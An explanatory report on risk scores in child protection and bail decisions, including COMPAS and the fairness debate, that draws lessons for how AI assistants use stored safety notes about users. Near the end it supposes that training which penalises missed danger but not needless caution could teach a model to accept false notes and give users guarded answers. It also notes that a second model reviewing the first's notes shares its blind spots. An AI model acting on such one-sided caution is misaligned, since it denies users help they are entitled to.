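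Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times more likely than other children to be rated high-risk. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that some of this difference may reflect real danger within families. They also call the pattern a feedback loop, because one child's contact with the agency brings suspicion on the rest of the family, which makes further contact more likely.

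The system's label had a weakness similar to Allegheny's. Its developers tested five possible outcomes and chose entry into a programme that separated children from their families, because that outcome was the easiest to predict. Many children who suffered serious harm never entered such a programme, sometimes because it was full. The system was therefore more likely to identify children who resembled the agency's past cases than those the agency had missed.

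Only about 3 in 1,000 children were separated from their families, so most of the system's alerts were wrong even by its own standard. It would flag 50 of every 1,000 children. Since it detected 73 percent of separations, about 2 of those 50 children would be separated from their families.

The developers excluded indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher predicted risk than other children, presumably because other facts in the records carried similar information. These results deserve some caution, because nobody outside the project can check them and Eticas had criticised the system publicly before auditing it. The report is unpublished, so affected families also cannot find out whether the government fixed anything.

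### "Has ever" facts about users

An AI assistant could record the same kind of permanent fact. "Has ever had an account banned" and "has ever discussed suicide" would stay true for life, while "sent three flagged messages in the past 30 days" would expire. OpenAI considers past violations when it chooses a penalty, but no AI laboratory is known to give every user a permanent risk score.

Users could come under suspicion by association through a shared computer, payment card or workplace account. If a company marked everyone who had ever shared a card with a banned user, a teenager's ban could follow a parent for years. Allegheny's experience suggests that the company could test any such fact by retraining the system without it, and restore it only if accuracy fell enough to justify a permanent mark.

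A flagging system trained on past bans would learn to predict which users the company had punished. If earlier filters often wrongly flagged security testers as criminals, and reviewers missed some of those errors, the new system would learn to flag security testers too. It might still score very well when tested on other past bans, because those would contain the same errors. It would also miss dangerous users who had never attracted attention.

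An AI company would have nothing like the hospital records that Allegheny's developers used. It could instead ask reviewers to read a random sample of conversations without telling them which ones the system had flagged. But if 1 user in 10,000 posed a real risk, reviewers would have to read the private conversations of about a million people to find 100 who did.

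## Human review of risk scores in child protection and courts

Agencies that use risk scores often say that the score is only advice and a person decides. Human review protects a family or a defendant only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong score and is free to depart from it. Child protection workers have recognised and overridden wrong scores fairly well when they knew things about a family that the score left out, and a randomised trial in Colorado suggests that children were safer when workers could see a score. The results from courts are weaker. Judges in Kentucky gradually moved back towards their old habits, and in a Wisconsin trial the score changed decisions but had no measurable effect on defendants' later behaviour.

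### Wrong scores in Allegheny

A software fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gave researchers an unplanned test of human review. After its launch in 2016, the tool sometimes read facts about a family as zero, so a family with earlier reports could appear to have none. Call screeners then saw a score based on the wrong facts.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what each score should have been and compared the displayed and corrected scores with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some errors triggered the default to investigate, which screeners could override only with a supervisor's approval. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all reports with this default, compared with 57 percent of those that had it by mistake.

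The screeners therefore noticed some of the false alarms, but they still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged families. They investigated about 45 percent of reports overall, which suggests that a mistaken label made an investigation more likely, although those families may have looked more worrying than average for other reasons.

Screeners were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. The investigators' findings supported these choices. The county accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases in the same range.

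Screeners corrected scores that were too high less reliably than scores that were too low. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families for whom the same score was correct. One likely reason is that the fault mostly left out family history, which screeners could see when they opened the file. Another is that screeners fear overlooking a child in danger more than investigating a family unnecessarily.

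De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several things that probably helped the screeners catch errors. The screeners knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the family in the county's database, which still held the correct facts. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether staff who have always worked with a score would catch as many errors.

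The test covered only wrong calculations from correct records. If someone had entered a false report in the database, the tool and the screener would both have relied on it. The study also treated the correctly calculated score as accurate, although a contaminated label could have made it too high.

### How workers changed the racial gap

Reviewers who disagree with a score can also change how an agency treats different groups. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions Allegheny's screeners made between 2016 and 2018 with those the tool would have made alone. They concluded that the tool would have produced a much larger gap between Black and white children.

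County staff then told the researchers that they should have used different data, partly because the variable that identified each child contained errors. The county supplied a new dataset in April 2022, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation with it.

| | First analysis | Repeat with the county's new data |
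|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0 and 51.0 percent | 67.9 and 50.0 percent |
| Workers with the tool: Black and white children investigated | 61.8 and 52.8 percent | 50.2 and 43.1 percent |
| Gap under the tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Gap under workers with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0 percent | 48.4 percent |
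| Accuracy of workers with the tool | 46.5 percent | 50.4 percent |

The main finding held after the correction, but it depends on a hypothetical rule under which every child the tool rated high-risk, or 58 percent of all children in the new data, would be investigated based on that rating alone. Workers investigated fewer children in both groups, and a lower overall rate tends to shrink a gap measured in percentage points. But the relative difference also shrank. Black children were 36 percent more likely than white children to be investigated under the hypothetical rule and 16 percent more likely under the workers' actual decisions.

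Little had changed from the period before the tool, when screeners investigated 50.5 percent of Black children and 42.7 percent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. Based on these figures, the workers mainly kept the tool from widening an existing gap.

The tool was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate in the second, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it judged workers by the outcomes the tool was trained to predict. A screener may be right to dismiss a report because the allegation is not neglect under the law, even if a court removes the child a year later for another reason.

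### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence in favour of risk scores comes from a large county in Colorado. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial there that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. A computer assigned each household to one of two groups the first time it appeared in a report, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. Workers could see risk scores for families in only one of the groups.

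Teams of about five workers make these decisions for the county. Every weekday morning, each team reads out the new reports, looks up the families' records and agrees on which reports to investigate. Like Allegheny's, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home, but it relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation. Workers were free to ignore the score, though their notes show they consulted it in at least 73 percent of cases.

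Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which avoids much of the problem of label contamination. The table shows the six kinds of visit they chose in advance as possible signs of abuse or neglect.

| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change when workers could see the score |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admission | 0.543 | −13 percent |
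| Injury | 0.166 | −21 percent |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12 percent |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44 percent |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34 percent |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16 percent |

All six fell, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. For injuries, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. An index combining the six types did fall significantly; chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 4.6 percent of the time. Grimon and Mills chose the six types in advance but not how to combine them, which weakens this result a little. Several other methods gave similar results.

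For 11 percent of the children whose scores should have been available, workers tried to look up the score while the tool was temporarily out of service. Those children fared about the same as children in the group without scores, as would be expected if the score itself made the difference.

Children were safer when teams had the score, seemingly because workers chose better among children with similar scores. The county investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the score, and workers didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, and investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent without it.

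The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When a score was available, workers wrote more often about siblings and custody, and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" more often. Because the score already summarised the family's history, they may have had more time to ask what had changed since the last report. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

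A child's risk score can conflict with the allegation in a new report. A child from a family with a long history will probably have a high score, but the county should not investigate if the new report describes nothing that state law defines as abuse or neglect. A child with no history may have a low score and still need an investigation because the caller clearly describes sexual abuse. The county trained its workers on examples like these before the trial.

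The evidence on unequal treatment is encouraging but limited. When workers had no score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. These gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller when workers had the score, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than for other low-scoring children, but the two rates were similar when teams had the score. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

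Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the tool's favor, that skipping an investigation workers had ordered would have left no child worse off. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, this rule did no better than workers who had the score. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did.

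The researchers worked with the tool's developers, and the trial took place in a single county, so an independent repeat elsewhere would be valuable. Still, the trial is evidence against the broad claim that risk scores do more harm than good. A fairly crude summary of old records seems to have helped experienced people protect children. They discussed the summary alongside the new allegation, however, so the result does not apply to a system that acts on the summary alone.

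### How much judges could gain from predictions

A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges in New York City with a model trained on past cases. In a simulation, using the model's predictions to choose whom to release could reduce misconduct before trial by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing misconduct.

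Selective labels complicated the comparison, since nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. To address this, the researchers used the largely random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release more people than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release, so they can use the model to identify the 10 riskiest to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the model's 80 got into trouble, the model's selection was better than the strict judge's. This comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved.

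In the working-paper version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) suggest that judges do worse partly because they respond to "noise" as if it were signal. A defendant's manner in court might be an example, if it sways the judge but has little to do with later behaviour. This is a serious objection to relying on human review, because extra information helps a reviewer only if it is relevant. The Allegheny screeners' extra information was a correct record of the family's past, while a judge's may be only an impression.

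But the simulation shows what could happen if the model's predictions determined who went to jail. Courts normally give the score to a judge, who can ignore it and may also care about things the model doesn't predict, such as whether a defendant will lose a job.

### Kentucky's judges

In Kentucky, practice fell far short of such a simulation. The state has used some form of pretrial risk score since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and a 2011 law required judges to consider it. A 2018 study by law professor Megan Stevenson, reported by The Intercept (2020), found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

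Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". A study that covered only the first few months in Kentucky would have greatly overstated the lasting benefit. The Colorado trial lasted 17 months, so it could also overstate any lasting benefit.

Judges also departed from the scores unevenly. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, Alex Albright's 2019 paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* found two reasons why the racial gap in Kentucky grew after the change. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the recommendations more often. Individual judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so Black defendants were less likely to benefit from those scores.

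In Allegheny, by contrast, workers' overrides made the gap smaller than the tool alone would have. Human review can make decisions more or less fair, because reviewers' judgement can correct a score's bias or introduce a new one.

In a later paper, Albright separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score. Kentucky's judges already had scores when the state began recommending lenient bail for some defendants. For defendants near the cut-off, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50 percent. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime if the official advice was to release. But the recommendations also widened the gap between how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail.

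Reviewers need protection from blame because some mistakes are more visible than others. If a judge releases a dangerous person, there may be a victim and a news story, but if a judge jails a harmless person, nobody can prove that the person would have behaved well. A high score probably makes this imbalance worse, because a judge who releases someone despite the score and turns out to be wrong has also ignored a written warning. Reviewers therefore have a reason to accept high scores without much question, even when the rules let them depart from any score.

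### The Dane County trial

The most direct test of whether a score improves bail decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, a common pretrial score based on age and criminal history. It rates defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and on their risk of committing a new offence, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A second set of rules turns these ratings into a bail recommendation.

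From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner, the court official who sets bail, received the score in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers to influence which cases came with a score.

PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing that shows how a score can settle a doubtful case. A prosecutor asked for a $300 cash payment from a man who had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The defence asked for a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying. The commissioner called it "a close call" and chose the signature bond, in line with the score.

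*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The score moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, 45 percent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the score, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. But 28 percent of all defendants whose commissioner had the score had a new offence or arrest before their case ended, compared with 27 percent of the others, a difference that chance can easily explain. Violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not change significantly.

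Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The score did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The type of bail also made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature bond but behave if they had to pay a small cash bail. For the other 95 percent, even a perfect prediction could not have helped the commissioner change the outcome.

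This second explanation also matters for AI assistants. Even when a note correctly identifies a dangerous user, a guarded answer prevents harm only if the user couldn't easily get the same information elsewhere. If withholding it makes no difference for most users with a note, giving them worse answers prevents very little harm.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed the trial's interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The decision-maker's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases when it was not shown and about 75 percent when it was. Showing the recommendation did not significantly change the share of mistaken decisions.

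The analysis avoids the problem of selective labels by subtraction. Suppose each half of the trial has 100 defendants, of whom N would behave well if released without bail. N is unknown, but the random split makes it reasonable to assume that it is about the same in both halves. If commissioners release 50 of these people without bail in one half and 45 in the other, they impose needless bail on N − 50 people in the first half and N − 45 in the second. The difference is five people, whatever N is.

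Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the recommendations with no human involved would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model asked to make the decisions also did worse than the human, although models have improved a great deal since 2024. So human review had some value in Dane County, even though the score did not, because it avoided errors that the recommendations alone would have caused.

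The county expanded the programme before the final results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The final report, which found no benefit, appeared four years later.

### The same score in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that judges in a second trial of the same score, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, were much harsher than the recommendations. In Dane County, the recommendations tended to be harsher than the human decisions when the two disagreed. When the recommendation was to release a defendant without cash bail, Utah judges who could not see it imposed cash bail about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for judges who could see it.

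Utah's judges made this first decision without a hearing. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the police about the arrest, and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. Neither the defendant nor a lawyer could point out a mistake. The arresting officer's account was almost the only description of what happened. This may help explain why the judges were so strict, though the trial did not test it.

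Imai and colleagues argue that even an accurate risk score measures the wrong thing. It estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, but the judge also needs to know what effect bail would have. Two defendants can have the same 30 percent risk of a new arrest if released. Cash bail might prevent one from offending, while the other might lose a job because of it and become more likely to offend. They propose "triage scores" that would account for both possibilities and for the harm of jailing someone needlessly.

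Whether showing judges the existing score improved their decisions in Utah depends on how one weighs these harms. Judges who saw the score imposed cash bail less often, so their decisions look better the more weight one gives to the harm of cash bail.

### What a reviewer needs

The cases suggest that to catch a wrong score, a reviewer needs information that the score doesn't already contain, time to consider it, and authority to depart from the score. This is a reasonable inference, but no study has tested it by varying these factors one at a time.

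The evidence is strongest for giving reviewers information that is independent of the score. Allegheny's screeners could compare a faulty score with the caller's account and the original records. The Colorado tool left out the new allegation, and Grimon and Mills think this may have helped by reminding workers that they had information the tool did not use. Giving a tool all the available information may make its predictions more accurate but leave the reviewer with nothing to check them against.

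Time matters because people under pressure tend to accept a machine's output. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research which found that time pressure and complex tasks can worsen this tendency, known as automation bias. In Colorado, the score helped most in the cases that teams discussed longest, though those were also the hardest cases, with the most room for improvement.

Staff may have the authority to override a risk score but find it hard to use. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a high-scoring report but not to investigate a low-scoring one. This rule makes sense if missing a child in danger is much worse than an unnecessary investigation, but it also means that false high scores go uncorrected more often than false low ones. An agency could reduce the imbalance by asking supervisors to also check a random sample of the high-scoring reports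 that screeners chose to investigate.

Even with all three, review can fail. Kentucky's judges had the authority to depart from risk scores, and some used it in ways that hurt Black defendants. An agency therefore also has to record overrides and compare them with later outcomes to learn whether its reviewers are correcting errors or adding them.

### When a model reviews a note about a user

As far as OpenAI has disclosed, no human checks a ChatGPT safety summary before it affects an answer, although its staff do review more serious steps such as bans. That leaves only the model reading the summary to catch a mistake in time. It has some of what a good reviewer needs.

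ChatGPT has some information independent of the stored note, because it can read the user's new message. It can also ask a question, which a Utah judge with a paper file could not. If a note suggests that a woman asking about painkillers is suicidal, ChatGPT can ask what the medicine is for, and she can explain that she has a bad back. But it cannot easily check her answer, and a person in danger may lie. If ChatGPT sees only the note and not the conversation behind it, it also has less background information than an Allegheny screener, who could open the family's file.

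A second model is less independent than a second person if both models learned from similar data. Suppose one model makes 1,000 mistakes when writing notes, and a second model reads the notes and catches 90 percent of the mistakes it would not have made itself. If the models share no weaknesses, the second model catches 900 mistakes. If 800 of the mistakes come from a shared weakness, such as taking dark fiction literally, it catches only 180, which is 90 percent of the other 200. Two models from the same company may well share such weaknesses, though OpenAI has published no measurements of this.

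A model is under less time pressure than a judge with a full caseload. It can reread a long conversation in seconds, and a company could use extra computing power for the rare answers that a note would change. But the model usually can't wait until the next day for more facts, as a child protection team sometimes can, because the user expects an answer right away.

Authority is the weakest of the three. ChatGPT is supposed to use a note only when it is relevant, so it can ignore one in a particular answer. But OpenAI has not described any way for ChatGPT to correct or delete a note it finds to be wrong. The woman with the bad back might get a full answer today and a guarded one next week, because the note would still be there. Training could also give a model the same one-sided incentive that a judge has. If OpenAI's tests penalised missed danger but not needless caution, the model would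 learn that accepting a false note was safer.

OpenAI could measure how well ChatGPT reviews notes by recreating the Allegheny accident with simulated users. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately giving screeners wrong scores about real families would be unethical, but a test with simulated users would put nobody at risk. OpenAI could plant false notes in some test conversations, leave true ones out of others, and count how often ChatGPT gave the right answer. If ChatGPT recovered from missing warnings much more often than from false ones, it would have the same weakness as the Allegheny screeners, with no colleague or supervisor to notice.

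## COMPAS in Broward County

Researchers usually test a risk score by comparing it with what later happened to the people scored. The best-known dispute over such a test concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, analysed the same records and found no bias. Both sides' main figures can be true because they measure different things. A deeper problem than the one they argued about is that both sides used arrests to decide who had committed a new crime.

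### What ProPublica measured

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Soon after an arrest, pretrial staff fill in a questionnaire from the defendant's answers and official records. The software then scores the defendant from 1 to 10 on each of three risks, which are committing a new offence, committing violence and missing court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Some courts also consult it at sentencing, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed with conditions in the Loomis case.

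ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the investigation. The journalists obtained the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, then searched court records by name and date of birth for new arrests within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a flag. The table gives their counts for the new-offence score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
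|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45 percent of the Black defendants and 23 percent of the white ones. The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among defendants whom police arrested again, 48 percent of the white defendants had low scores, compared with 28 percent of the Black defendants. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and the same later outcome.

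In *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, since renamed equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Its main argument is that a COMPAS flag meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants, since police later arrested 63 percent of the flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of the flagged white ones. The company also argues that COMPAS ranked defendants equally well in each group, and ProPublica's analysis supports this. COMPAS put two defendants of the same race in the right order about 62 percent of the time, whether they were Black or white.

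### Why both sides' numbers can be true

ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same number of errors by different totals. Judged by new arrests, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants. ProPublica divided 805 by the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest and got 45 percent. Northpointe divided it by the 2,174 Black defendants COMPAS had flagged and got 37 percent, close to the 41 percent for white defendants.

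Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these measures constrain each other:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group with a new arrest. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people with a new arrest. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score did not flag.

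The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 75 percent means one wrong flag for every three correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

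| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| p / (1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| False positive rate (product of the last three) | 0.448 | 0.235 |

The biggest difference is in p / (1 − p), the ratio of people with a new arrest to people without one. It was about 106 to 100 among Black defendants and 65 to 100 among white defendants. If PPV is the same, a group with more people to flag correctly will also have more wrong flags, and those wrong flags will fall on a smaller number of people with no new arrest.

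If COMPAS had produced a PPV of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent for both groups, its false positive rate would still have been 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. When base rates differ between groups, a score cannot have equal PPVs, false positive rates and false negative rates unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

### What the theorem leaves open

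Chouldechova's result proves that some imbalance was unavoidable if Northpointe kept PPV equal, but not that the imbalance had to be this large or that equal PPV was the right goal.

Lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate while keeping PPV equal would have required COMPAS to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants whom police arrested again, instead of 28 percent. Using a different cut-off for each race could equalise both error rates, but courts would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. Chouldechova thinks letting PPV differ may be best in some cases, and notes that even a small difference allows much more freedom to reduce the gap in error rates.

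The choice depends partly on what a flag leads to. If every medium or high score added 30 days in jail, Black defendants with no later arrest would spend an average of 13.5 extra days there, compared with 7 for white defendants, even with equal PPV. If a flag led only to a text message about the next court date, the same gap in false positive rates would do much less harm, and a court might reasonably care more that a flag meant the same thing for everyone.

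A developer also shouldn't use the theorem to excuse a gap it has not tried to reduce. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites research showing that there are almost always several equally accurate models for the same task, some of which treat groups more equally. Matching COMPAS's accuracy would not be hard, because it was right about 65 percent of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice.

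The formula also takes the base rates as given, but the 51 and 39 percent figures are rates of new arrests. Nobody knows the rates of new crimes.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

Police fail to identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. A defendant with no new arrest may therefore have committed several burglaries. A defendant who is arrested again may also be innocent, so a new arrest is a contaminated label, like a child's removal from home in Allegheny County.

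Arrest data are less reliable for comparing groups when police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found such a difference in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of incidents with a white offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62 and 44 percent) and robbery (36 and 19 percent), and small for murder and rape.

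Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. For simple assault, the arrest rate was 26 percent in Memphis and 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But 89 percent of the offenders in Memphis were Black, compared with 57 percent in Nashville. A score trained on arrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate the risk posed by offenders in Memphis. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

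Drug arrests probably have the opposite bias. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. A score that predicts any new arrest combines these errors, so no single adjustment for race would correct it.

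Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrest records exaggerate the risk posed by Black defendants for violent crime as well, and that models such as COMPAS amplify this bias. They conclude that making a score fairer need not make it worse at predicting crime, even if it becomes worse at predicting arrests. This reasoning is sound, because arrests are a faulty measure of crime and a score that predicts them less well is not necessarily worse. But they have no data on actual offending to show that a fairer score predicts crime better. Their claim about violent crime also fits poorly with the 2021 arrest figures, although those figures cover only crimes known to police and so don't measure how often police arrest people when no crime has occurred.

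The 2020 study tested how much undetected crime could change conclusions about COMPAS. In one scenario, Black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate, but police caught every Black reoffender and missed some white ones. About 12 percent of the white defendants would then have reoffended without being caught. The figures in the table come from applying the study's formulas to ProPublica's counts. The ranges are wide because nobody knows what COMPAS scores the undetected reoffenders had.

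| | Black defendants | White defendants, measured by arrests | White defendants, possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45 percent | 23 percent | 5 to 29 percent |
| False negative rate | 28 percent | 48 percent | 37 to 60 percent |
| PPV | 63 percent | 59 percent | 59 to 94 percent |

Even if Black and white defendants reoffended at equal rates, the gaps in both error rates would remain. Northpointe's defence would probably fail too, because the same flag would indicate a much higher risk of reoffending in a white defendant. If the white reoffenders police missed had scored like those they caught, about 77 percent of flagged white defendants would have reoffended, compared with 63 percent of flagged Black defendants.

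The researchers chose this scenario partly because it simplified the mathematics. Evidence on robbery and assault suggests that police may miss more Black offenders, which would shift the results in the opposite direction. In either case, a score that looks fair when tested against arrests may be unfair as a prediction of crime.

### Errors in the Broward data

ProPublica also mistakenly included 998 people with new arrests in its data. It meant to study only people it could follow for two years, which should have excluded anyone scored after April 1, 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied this cut-off only to people with no new arrest.

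| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51 percent | 43 percent | 39 percent | 30 percent |
| PPV | 63 percent | 55 percent | 59 percent | 49 percent |
| False positive rate | 45 percent | 45 percent | 23 percent | 23 percent |

ProPublica's main finding still holds because the false positive rate depends only on people with no new arrest, and the mistake did not affect them. Northpointe had used the same data without noticing the mistake, which affected its figures more. After the correction, about half of the flagged white defendants had no new arrest, and the difference in PPV between the groups grew from 4 to 6 points.

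In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues describe further weaknesses. A score meant to guide release before trial should predict what happens before the case ends, but the two-year follow-up, a period ProPublica took from Northpointe's own guide, included arrests long after that. Selective labels are a problem here, as in other bail data. Bao and colleagues also cite a study by Lum and colleagues, which found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people designated as Black.

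The label for missing court, which officials may call "flight risk", has a similar weakness because people also miss hearings when they cannot get time off work or have no transport. A score trained on missed hearings could rate a parent without a car as likely to run away, when a lift to court would solve the problem.

Many computer scientists have used the Broward data to test new methods for making algorithms fair. Bao and colleagues advise against this because such tests treat arrests as an accurate record of who reoffended. A method that makes COMPAS look fairer on these records may only equalise errors in predicting whom the police will arrest.

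### How a biased score can look accurate

Unequal policing can make a useless score pass a test. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, each with 1,000 people on release. In each district, 200 commit a new crime. Police patrol North heavily and catch 120 of its offenders, but only 40 in South. A score that flags everyone in North and nobody in South contains no information about who will commit a crime. The table shows how it would perform.

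| | Tested against arrests | Tested against crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people with the outcome | 12 percent | 20 percent |
| Unflagged people with the outcome | 4 percent | 20 percent |
| Pairs ranked correctly, counting ties as half | 64 percent | 50 percent |

When the score is tested against arrests, flagged people seem three times as dangerous as the rest. It also ranks 64 percent of pairs correctly, about the same as ProPublica found for COMPAS. COMPAS uses age and criminal history, which probably help predict future crime, so it is probably more informative than the score in this example. But its accuracy in predicting arrests cannot show how much of that accuracy comes from predicting crime and how much from predicting where police will look.

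Adding more data to a risk model can make its predictions of crime worse. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) imagine two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offences. They are therefore less likely to offend again, but may be more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model would improve its predictions of arrest but make its predictions of crime less accurate.

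The researchers prove more generally that developers should leave out a fact if, among people who are otherwise alike in the model, it is linked to more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. Checking this requires some knowledge of actual crime, which developers lack. On an ordinary accuracy test, the model would score better with the neighbourhood included.

### Testing an assistant's flags

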